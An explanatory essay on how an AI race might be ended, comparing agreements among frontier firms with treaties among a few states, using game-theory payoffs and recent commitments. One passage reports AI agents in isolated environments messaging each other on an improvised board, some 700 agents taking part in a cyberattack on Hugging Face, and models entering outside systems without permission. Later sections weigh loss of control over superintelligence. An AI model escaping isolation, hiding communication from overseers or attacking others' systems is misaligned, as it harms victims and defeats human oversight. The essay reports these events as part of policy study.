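# Ending the AI race: agreement among a few states or among many firms

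## What an AI race is and who could agree to end it

An AI race is a competition in which each developer gains by moving faster, even though all of them would be safer if all moved more slowly. Most developers are private companies, and each works under a government that has its own reasons to want the lead. They are usually racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. Testing, security and research on controlling such systems take time, so a developer that expects to fall behind by doing this work has a reason to skimp on it. An exit from the race would be an arrangement under which the parties slow down, stop or pool their work and none gains by breaking it. Some proposals rely on agreement among the competing companies, others on agreement among a few states.

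At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer it, but both said they could not slow down alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that every company "and country" faces the same competitive pressure, in a statement reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same reasoning to countries in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for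 someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Why developers who prefer caution may still race

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must either hold back or race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs below to represent how advocates of racing see this choice, a view they go on to reject. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
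|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A score of 4 means getting powerful AI while the rival does not have it, and 0 means being the one without it. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

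An AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The parties can end up racing even if they are all careful and right about the risks. Talking doesn't help much, because each party does best by promising to hold back and then racing.

The incentives change if mutual restraint is worth 5 to each party instead of 3, perhaps because both have come to think the shared danger is worse than they had supposed. If B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back too and only 4 by racing. If B races, A should still race, since 2 beats 0. So if both hold back, or both race, neither party wants to change course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after an image of Rousseau's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, includes the standard version, in which either of two hunters can catch a hare alone but catching a stag requires both. A hunter who goes for the stag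 while the other goes for a hare risks coming home with nothing.

If B holds back with probability *p*, A gets an average of 5*p* by holding back and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2, by racing. A therefore does better on average by holding back only when *p* is above two-thirds. In the original table, holding back would be better only if 3*p* exceeded 2*p* + 2, which is impossible for any probability. The two-thirds shouldn't be taken literally, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but every stag hunt has some such threshold.

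Their own argument against racing changes three of the payoffs. They lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because, they argue, hurried development raises several separate catastrophic risks. They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect, and they raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation has its own benefits. The result is again a stag hunt, and with these payoffs A should hold back if it thinks B is at least somewhat more than one-third likely to do so.

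It is unclear whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Journalists mostly describe a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), while the executives' own words sound more like a stag hunt. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis answered "I think so." His answer doesn't settle the question, because a party in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome an enforced joint pause (3 is better than 2). The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped and that nobody would punish it for carrying on, and no one has observed that situation. Companies' lobbying gives some reason for suspicion. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory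 outside audits while its leaders called for restraint.

Which game the parties are playing may also differ from one decision to the next. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same ambiguity arose among states before AI. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups as both games in 1978. The difference matters because a party assured that the other side will cooperate has reason to cooperate too in a stag hunt, but still gains by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

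The parties to an AI race may see no dilemma at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Game theorists call a single round of this game Deadlock. Both players do better when both race than when both hold back, so they have nothing to negotiate. This changes only because unsafe play builds up a risk of ruin over the whole game. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, so mutual restraint is better only if the risk of ruin is above about 13 per cent. An official who puts that risk at 1 per cent and an engineer who puts it at 20 per cent could therefore disagree about whether an agreement is worth having, even if they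 agree on every other number.

### The parties: firms and the states that host them

The parties to an agreement could be frontier firms, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, or they could be states. For the firms there is a usable list in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades that the US nonprofit published in July. It covers nine companies:

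- United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East)
- China: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai
- France: Mistral

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to a US company, which gives Britain some hold over it too.

The institute required its list to include at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although the firm had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection in April. It left out ByteDance, even though the firm's Dola-Seed 2.0 was China's top model in March and only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one on a public leaderboard, as Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford's annual AI Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts China further back. It finds that US developers have built every model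 at the very front since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. So a strict definition of "frontier" covers a handful of firms in one country, while a looser one covers about ten firms and involves at least two governments that regard each other as rivals.

The states and firms that could agree to end an AI race overlap, because the firms operate inside the states. Governments generally do not train frontier models. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's index tracked in 2022. A president who signed a limit on training would therefore have to get several companies to obey it. Those companies would probably not have taken part in the talks, since international organisations are poorly suited to private members and often oppose admitting them.

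A firm can keep a promise only if its government allows it. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions were later placed on OpenAI's Sol model. A government that can suspend a release could presumably also forbid a company to let inspectors from a Chinese competitor into its data centres, or press it to work faster.

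At Davos, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would become a "competition between me and Demis", and that he was confident the two of them could work that out (the wording comes from notes of the session by Stellar Moments). In his account, an agreement between two company heads depends on US policy on chip exports to China.

In the 2010s, most writers on AI races had laboratories in mind rather than states: academics built formal models of competing development teams, OpenAI's 2018 charter included a merge-and-assist clause (a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival close to AGI and help it instead), and researchers in 2019 addressed their call for cooperation to AI companies. By 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI,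 and in 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the story of a race between the United States and China has taken hold in the United States, although China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, the story is itself dangerous, because in a stag hunt a party convinced that the other will race should race too, which gives the other grounds for the same belief.

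### What an agreement would have to contain

Whoever the parties are, they need terms, verification, enforcement and some way to deal with newcomers.

An agreement has to specify what the parties will refrain from, and when the restraint begins and ends. It could ban AGI for a time, or require safety tests without limiting capability. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause in 2026, and Hassabis said he would support one, but the Future of Life Institute found that the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would decide. The proposals would also take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

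Verification is how one party checks that another keeps the agreement. In a stag hunt, it is the main support for cooperation because it raises *p*. Frontier training still seems to need very large computing clusters, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider relatively easy to monitor, though more efficient algorithms would allow training at smaller, less visible sites. Inspection can also expose secrets that a party has good reason to keep. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026).

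Enforcement changes the payoffs. If any party that races in the first table is charged a penalty greater than 1, a lone racer ends up with less than 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Once the penalty exceeds 2, holding back is best whatever the other party does. Weaker verification requires larger penalties. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalties must be twice as large to have the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the penalties for breaking an AGI agreement would have to be very strong, and they find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Penalties also require someone who can impose them. A government can fine two firms that both cheat, but there is no higher authority to penalize two great powers that do the same.

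Newcomers are a problem because followers are close behind the leaders. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. If the signatories stopped and everyone else kept up the same pace, outsiders would catch up within a year. They might well slow down, since followers learn partly from the leaders' models, sometimes by training directly on their outputs. Even so, an agreement meant to last for years would have to admit followers as they caught up or control something they need, most obviously advanced chips.

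## The case for agreement among firms

Agreement looks easier to reach among a few companies than among governments. Only a handful of companies are at the front, and three of them (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) were enough to start talks on a common safety body in 2026. Many of the people involved have also worked together. Jack Clark presented OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, to Congress in 2018 and now works at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had earlier worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). And because the firms train similar models by similar methods, a safety test that one develops will often work at the others.

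Firms also encounter the dangers before anyone else. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks, in software environments meant to isolate them, were exchanging messages on an improvised board. In July about 700 agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed these events from public disclosures. They only partly support the case for agreement among firms. OpenAI had the first signs two months before the public heard anything, but it misread them, and it recognised its own models' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into outside systems without permission, so at least three firms now have similar reasons to share information.

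A firm can act on such evidence without waiting for a legislature. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing under its own rules when its model Astra approached the level of hacking ability that the company calls critical. Hassabis called in July for a US organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, and by mid-September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. President Trump had dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes". If Washington won't act, people who favour this route would rather have the firms agree on something than wait, though they don't usually claim that firms can manage everything themselves.

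### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The boldest promise of this kind by any firm is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. Clark (2018) told Congress that month that the Charter governed how OpenAI approached its mission. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This promise is known as the merge-and-assist clause, although the Charter does not mention merging.

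The clause could give a leading firm time to test its system. Suppose the firm is three months ahead and wants to spend three months on tests before going further. If its rival keeps working, the lead will be gone by the time the tests end, so the firm may decide to skip them. Under the clause, the rival would stop, and its engineers could help with the tests. The promise might also help earlier, since a firm that expects help from its rivals near the end has less reason to hurry now.

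OpenAI left nearly all the terms open, however. It said that it would settle the specifics "in case-by-case agreements" and that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. "Success" presumably means building AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But it could also mean building AGI safely, and a rival might have a good chance of building AGI but a poor chance of doing so safely. OpenAI also did not say whose estimate would count. By default, its own directors would decide whether their firm had to stop.

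The Charter does not define "value-aligned" either. The most natural reading is that the rival would have to share the aims OpenAI sets out elsewhere in the document, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not concentrating power unduly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would no doubt say that they do. Others would disagree. In September 2026, Cohere's chief executive accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A government project would raise more serious doubts. Directors who did not want to stop could almost always find some way in which a rival fell short.

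Assistance could mean sharing safety research, handing over computing power and staff, or even selling the company. A firm that had stopped competing might still be free to sell its existing products. Read narrowly, the promise requires very little of OpenAI, but selling the company would need other people's consent. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's nonprofit parent must approve certain large asset sales in writing and must give the state at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

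It is hard to see who could make OpenAI keep the promise. A contract needs another party, and OpenAI made its promise to the whole world. The project that stood to benefit was unnamed and had given nothing in return, so it would struggle to sue. No other frontier firm appears to have made a comparable public promise, so OpenAI couldn't expect its rivals to do the same if it were ahead.

### Two firms that each believe they are ahead

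Suppose two firms, A and B, have both adopted OpenAI's clause, are equally advanced, and release their models six months after finishing them. A's engineers can see their own unfinished work but only B's public models, which are six months old. If they compare the two directly, A seems to be six months ahead. B's engineers see the reverse. Each firm puts its own chance of reaching AGI within two years at 70 per cent and its rival's at 60 per cent.

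The illustrative trigger is now met twice over, because each firm thinks that the other has a better-than-even chance. But the clause applies only if the rival is likely to get there first, and neither firm believes that. Both carry on, and each may sincerely expect a call from the other offering to help. (If they ignored the question of who was ahead and applied the number alone, both would stop, and each would look for a project to assist that no longer existed. That would be an accidental pause, and possibly a better outcome than the one OpenAI had in mind.)

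Now suppose that A is four months ahead and keeps its models private for six months. B's staff still see themselves as two months ahead. On this simple comparison, B notices that it is behind only when A's lead is longer than six months. B can try to correct for this, but it has to guess how much A is holding back, and the people guessing have spent years trying to win. The problem gets worse as firms keep their strongest models private for longer.

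Firms A and B could compare their progress, but A would have a reason to exaggerate its lead, since B would come and work for it if convinced. B could also accept A's lead but object to its safety practices. A neutral evaluator with access to both firms might settle the facts, and the beginnings of such a system exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work on site to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. Comparing OpenAI's progress toward AGI with its rivals' is a different job, though, and would require the rivals to give evaluators access too. Even then, a lead of a few weeks might disappear with the next training run.

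### What became of the promise

Simon Willison, a software developer, looked through archived copies and found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. The clause gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for concessions. One concession to California was that the new corporation would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

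This requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and describes its contents as the company's working principles. It is much less clear whether OpenAI is also required to keep each promise in the Charter. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The coalition also welcomed the concession, but thought the clause would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear.

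The memorandum may offer another way to give the clause force. It requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. OpenAI said it adopted the clause for safety reasons. If a decision to stop and assist a rival counts as a safety matter, the directors could not refuse merely because it would ruin the shareholders. California could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security", and no attorney general is known to have tried this argument.

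By March 2026 some critics were arguing that the trigger had been met, because Altman's own forecasts put AGI within about two years and rivals' models outranked OpenAI's on public leaderboards. The forecasts are the stronger evidence, and they have since become bolder. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI, for internal use, by the end of 2026. If OpenAI is that close, a rival at the same level surely has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But OpenAI could use the same forecast to argue that the trigger has not been met, because a company that expects AGI within months does not think a rival will get there first. Leaderboards rank only released models, so they cannot show which firm is ahead.

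In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles, written by Altman, that omit the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a weaker commitment, because it has no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stopping, but it may be a more practical plan, since firms can pause together without first agreeing on who is ahead. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but gave no reason for omitting the earlier promise. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a broader shift from the long-term safety of AGI towards the economic and political effects of AI today.

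But the Charter still stands alongside the new principles. Its full text, including the promise, was on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. OpenAI's public policy agenda, also from that June, said the five new principles guide its work. The company has therefore told California that it will use one set of principles while telling the public that another guides it. The two sets do not contradict each other, and OpenAI could say that it follows both. The coalition has asked OpenAI to state, in the first annual report required by the 2025 agreements, whether it still accepts the older promise and what it has done to prepare to keep it.

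### What makes cooperation between developers likelier

Even a perfectly drafted merge-and-assist clause would apply only near the end of a race. Long before that, firms must repeatedly decide how much to spend on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but that these pressures may be too weak in AI, where outsiders understand the risks poorly and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and Brundage were then at OpenAI, and Askell has since moved to Anthropic.

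Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make a developer more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to the payoffs in the games described earlier, and the fifth, trust, corresponds to *p*, the probability that the other party holds back. The table applies each factor to the stag hunt in which mutual restraint is worth 5. Askell and colleagues gave no such numbers.

| Factor | What it means for A | Change in A's payoff | A holds back if *p* is above |
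|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | B seems more likely to hold back | none, but *p* rises | 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | 5 becomes 6 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings less | 4 becomes 3 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

A one-point change in any payoff lowers how confident a firm must be that others will hold back from two-thirds to a half. Firms therefore don't have to trust one another more to cooperate. They could, for example, share the profits from a safe system or win customers by being careful, so that a firm loses less by holding back alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, it takes at least two such changes to make holding back worthwhile, such as a higher value on joint restraint and a smaller prize for racing alone.

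Shared downside is probably the factor that has changed most for firms since 2019. Several of their models have broken into other organisations' computers, and their chief executives now talk openly about catastrophe. But the reward for racing alone has presumably grown too, because a lead in AI is worth far more than it was when hardly anyone paid for a language model.

Askell and colleagues also suggested that firms could correct mistaken beliefs about how avoidable the race is, work together on shared research problems, open their development to outside oversight, and reward high safety standards. The industry has since tried some version of most of these measures.

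### Industry bodies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund safety research and publish shared guidance on testing, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that they had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Exchanging this information helps build trust and spares each firm from discovering the same flaw separately. But the members have not given the Forum power to delay a model or punish anyone, so the Forum does little to change what a firm gains by racing.

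Firms went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do as a model came close to posing them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

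That last commitment is a conditional pause, and a Chinese firm signed it alongside the American firms. It is probably the best evidence that companies in different countries can agree even when their governments have not. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

Outsiders can check whether a company has a safety framework more easily than they can measure its quality. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent,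 so firms could improve a good deal just by borrowing from one another.

Those scores measure only the documents, and a company could write a good framework and ignore it. Outsiders can't easily judge a company's conduct, and disputes so far have mostly been about disclosure and timing. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to rule on the dispute.

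### Promises that depend on rivals

Several firms have made their safety promises depend on what other firms do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society effectively only if other developers provided similar protection.

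Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever anyone else did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, reasoning that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

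Anthropic's condition applies to a firm that believes it is ahead, whereas OpenAI's Charter requires the firm that is behind to stop. If two firms each believe they are ahead, neither would stop under the Charter, but both would delay under Anthropic's condition if both had adopted it and saw a serious risk. Unfortunately, a firm that wanted to carry on under Anthropic's condition would only have to conclude that it was second.

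In a stag hunt, matching conditional promises could amount to an agreement, so conditions of this kind aren't necessarily a betrayal. But the firms' published promises don't yet match. Each firm has its own thresholds and its own idea of what counts as a comparable safeguard, so one may think it has kept to the common standard while another thinks it no longer has to.

OpenAI's promises have also become narrower in a different way. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and it can be penalized under California law for breaking this framework. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition hostile to OpenAI, points out that the new document omits several of its provisions, including the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of ability. OpenAI also committed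 in the older framework to working with outside testers, but in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI might answer that a legal filing need not contain everything a company intends to do, but the penalties apply only to the newer, weaker promises.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet added the stronger safeguards for that level to its framework, though it had said it would do so before any model reached it. OpenAI had slowed its training in August while it worked on new protections, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon. The framework therefore caused a pause, but OpenAI alone decided what would end it.

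### A standards body for the frontier

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a plan that would take some of these decisions away from individual firms. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed that they were discussing it even before Amodei called for a slower pace in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan would create a body of that name modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Hassabis has said that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power.

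A shared body could solve many of the problems with separate frameworks. It could set one threshold for everybody, and its testers could see unreleased models at several firms, so A and B would no longer have to guess about each other. But it would probably have less power than FINRA to enforce its rules. Most American brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The three AI firms first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. Cohere's complaint about a cartel also points to a legal problem, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

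OpenAI has suggested what a common rule might contain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not yet said where the first threshold should lie or how a developer would pass.

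## The case for agreement among a few states

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their standards body, a member that dislikes a ruling can leave, and companies in China can ignore it. Governments can bind every company on their territory, and most frontier AI companies are in the United States or China. Supporters of a treaty therefore think these two governments could end the AI race, which a dozen companies could not do by agreement among themselves.

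The US government has made private companies comply with international agreements before. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, it passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply, and after ratifying the Montreal Protocol, it banned substances that damage the ozone layer. It also keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite these cases as precedents for supervising data centres in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Their paper includes the full text of a proposed treaty to prevent this.

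Governments can also control the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies supply most of the specialised memory. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses too much land and electricity to hide, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Governments can demand sales records, search buildings and stop shipments at the border, none of which a company can do to a rival.

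However, most of these suppliers are outside the United States and China. Washington has some control over them through its export rules, but a treaty would still need help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. China is also building its own chip industry, which outsiders will have less control over.

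An agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first, but not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and no others did, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### What people thought in 2018

*Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, was an early attempt to work out how great powers might cooperate on AGI, using the United States and China as test cases. It came out of a 2018 meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful new technologies. People from OpenAI and DeepMind attended the meeting.

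Their most durable argument is that the closer one developer comes to AGI, the more reason others have to stop it, "potentially at all costs". The leader could promise that its system was safe and would benefit everyone, but it could not prove this, and even a suspicion that it was close might provoke an attack. They also advised governments to begin with small, concrete problems, such as rules for driverless cars, to get some practice at cooperating before the stakes rose. Later proposals for a treaty still start small.

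Duettmann and colleagues' doubts about monitoring have held up less well. Satellites can spot a uranium enrichment plant or a rocket site, but in 2018 nobody knew what hardware AGI would need. Development costs were falling, and they thought that even small groups might eventually build AGI and so have little reason to join a coalition. Frontier training has since come to depend on enormous data centres, which makes an agreement among a few states look much more feasible, though better algorithms could eventually reduce that dependence and prove the 2018 paper right.

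Duettmann and colleagues were also unsure that governments should lead. They thought large institutions were slow, and they pointed out that states had arguably pursued the wrong goals in the nuclear arms race. They expected Congress to do little about AI and US policy to depend on existing doctrine and the priorities of individual leaders in the executive branch. Their forecast was good, since the Commerce Department, not Congress, suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. So the US government can certainly compel its firms, but its demands may change with the people in office.

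### Why the race may not be worth winning

The usual argument for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that no state can allow a rival to have that advantage, so the United States must build superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this argument but argue that those assumptions support cooperation instead.

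They first set out the conditions under which the advantage would be decisive. The leap in capability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to destroy American cities. And governments would have to care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do, since otherwise they would have no reason to race.

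Under these assumptions, a US project looks to China like a plan to make its nuclear deterrent useless. China might then launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps using only cyberweapons, rather than wait until it was defenceless. Beijing could also read about American intentions in public statements, such as Amodei's in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

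They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but projects of this size are very hard to hide. China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Spying adds to the danger, because if China can steal the American model, the lead disappears, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

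Even if the United States builds superintelligence first, it would have a system that could defeat any army, including America's own if the system's makers lost control of it. A sudden leap in capability would also leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system, and a race would pull money and people away from that work. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, only arguing that it is more likely, and would be worse, if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage.

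Even if the AI follows orders, those orders would come from a handful of officials or executives. An AI that can overpower China could presumably also overpower Congress and the courts, so the United States could lose the democracy it was racing to protect even if it won. A hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to prevent this.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold in the earlier stag hunt was two in three. If Katzke and Futerman's numbers are even roughly right, a treaty could hold despite a great deal of suspicion and very imperfect inspections.

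### How dangerous do governments think racing is?

The assumption of a decisive advantage may be false. The political scientist James Fearon argues against it in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He thinks that even a state with AGI could hardly be sure of destroying all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, because it could not rehearse the attack and the opponent could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or smuggle bombs into cities.

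This does not refute Katzke and Futerman, who borrowed the assumption from the people they were criticising. If Fearon is right, the United States has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack. But the case for a treaty loses some of its urgency too. Fearon worries more that AGI would help terrorists make biological and chemical weapons, and he thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing that. An agreement on this alone would be much narrower than a halt to AI development. (It also matters what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, notes that a government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.)

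The weaker premise is that governments will see the dangers of racing as clearly as the gains from winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, and that such states would find even victory hardly worth having. They assign a payoff of 2 to winning alone and 10 to mutual restraint. Another example in the paper shows how much depends on this premise. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead.

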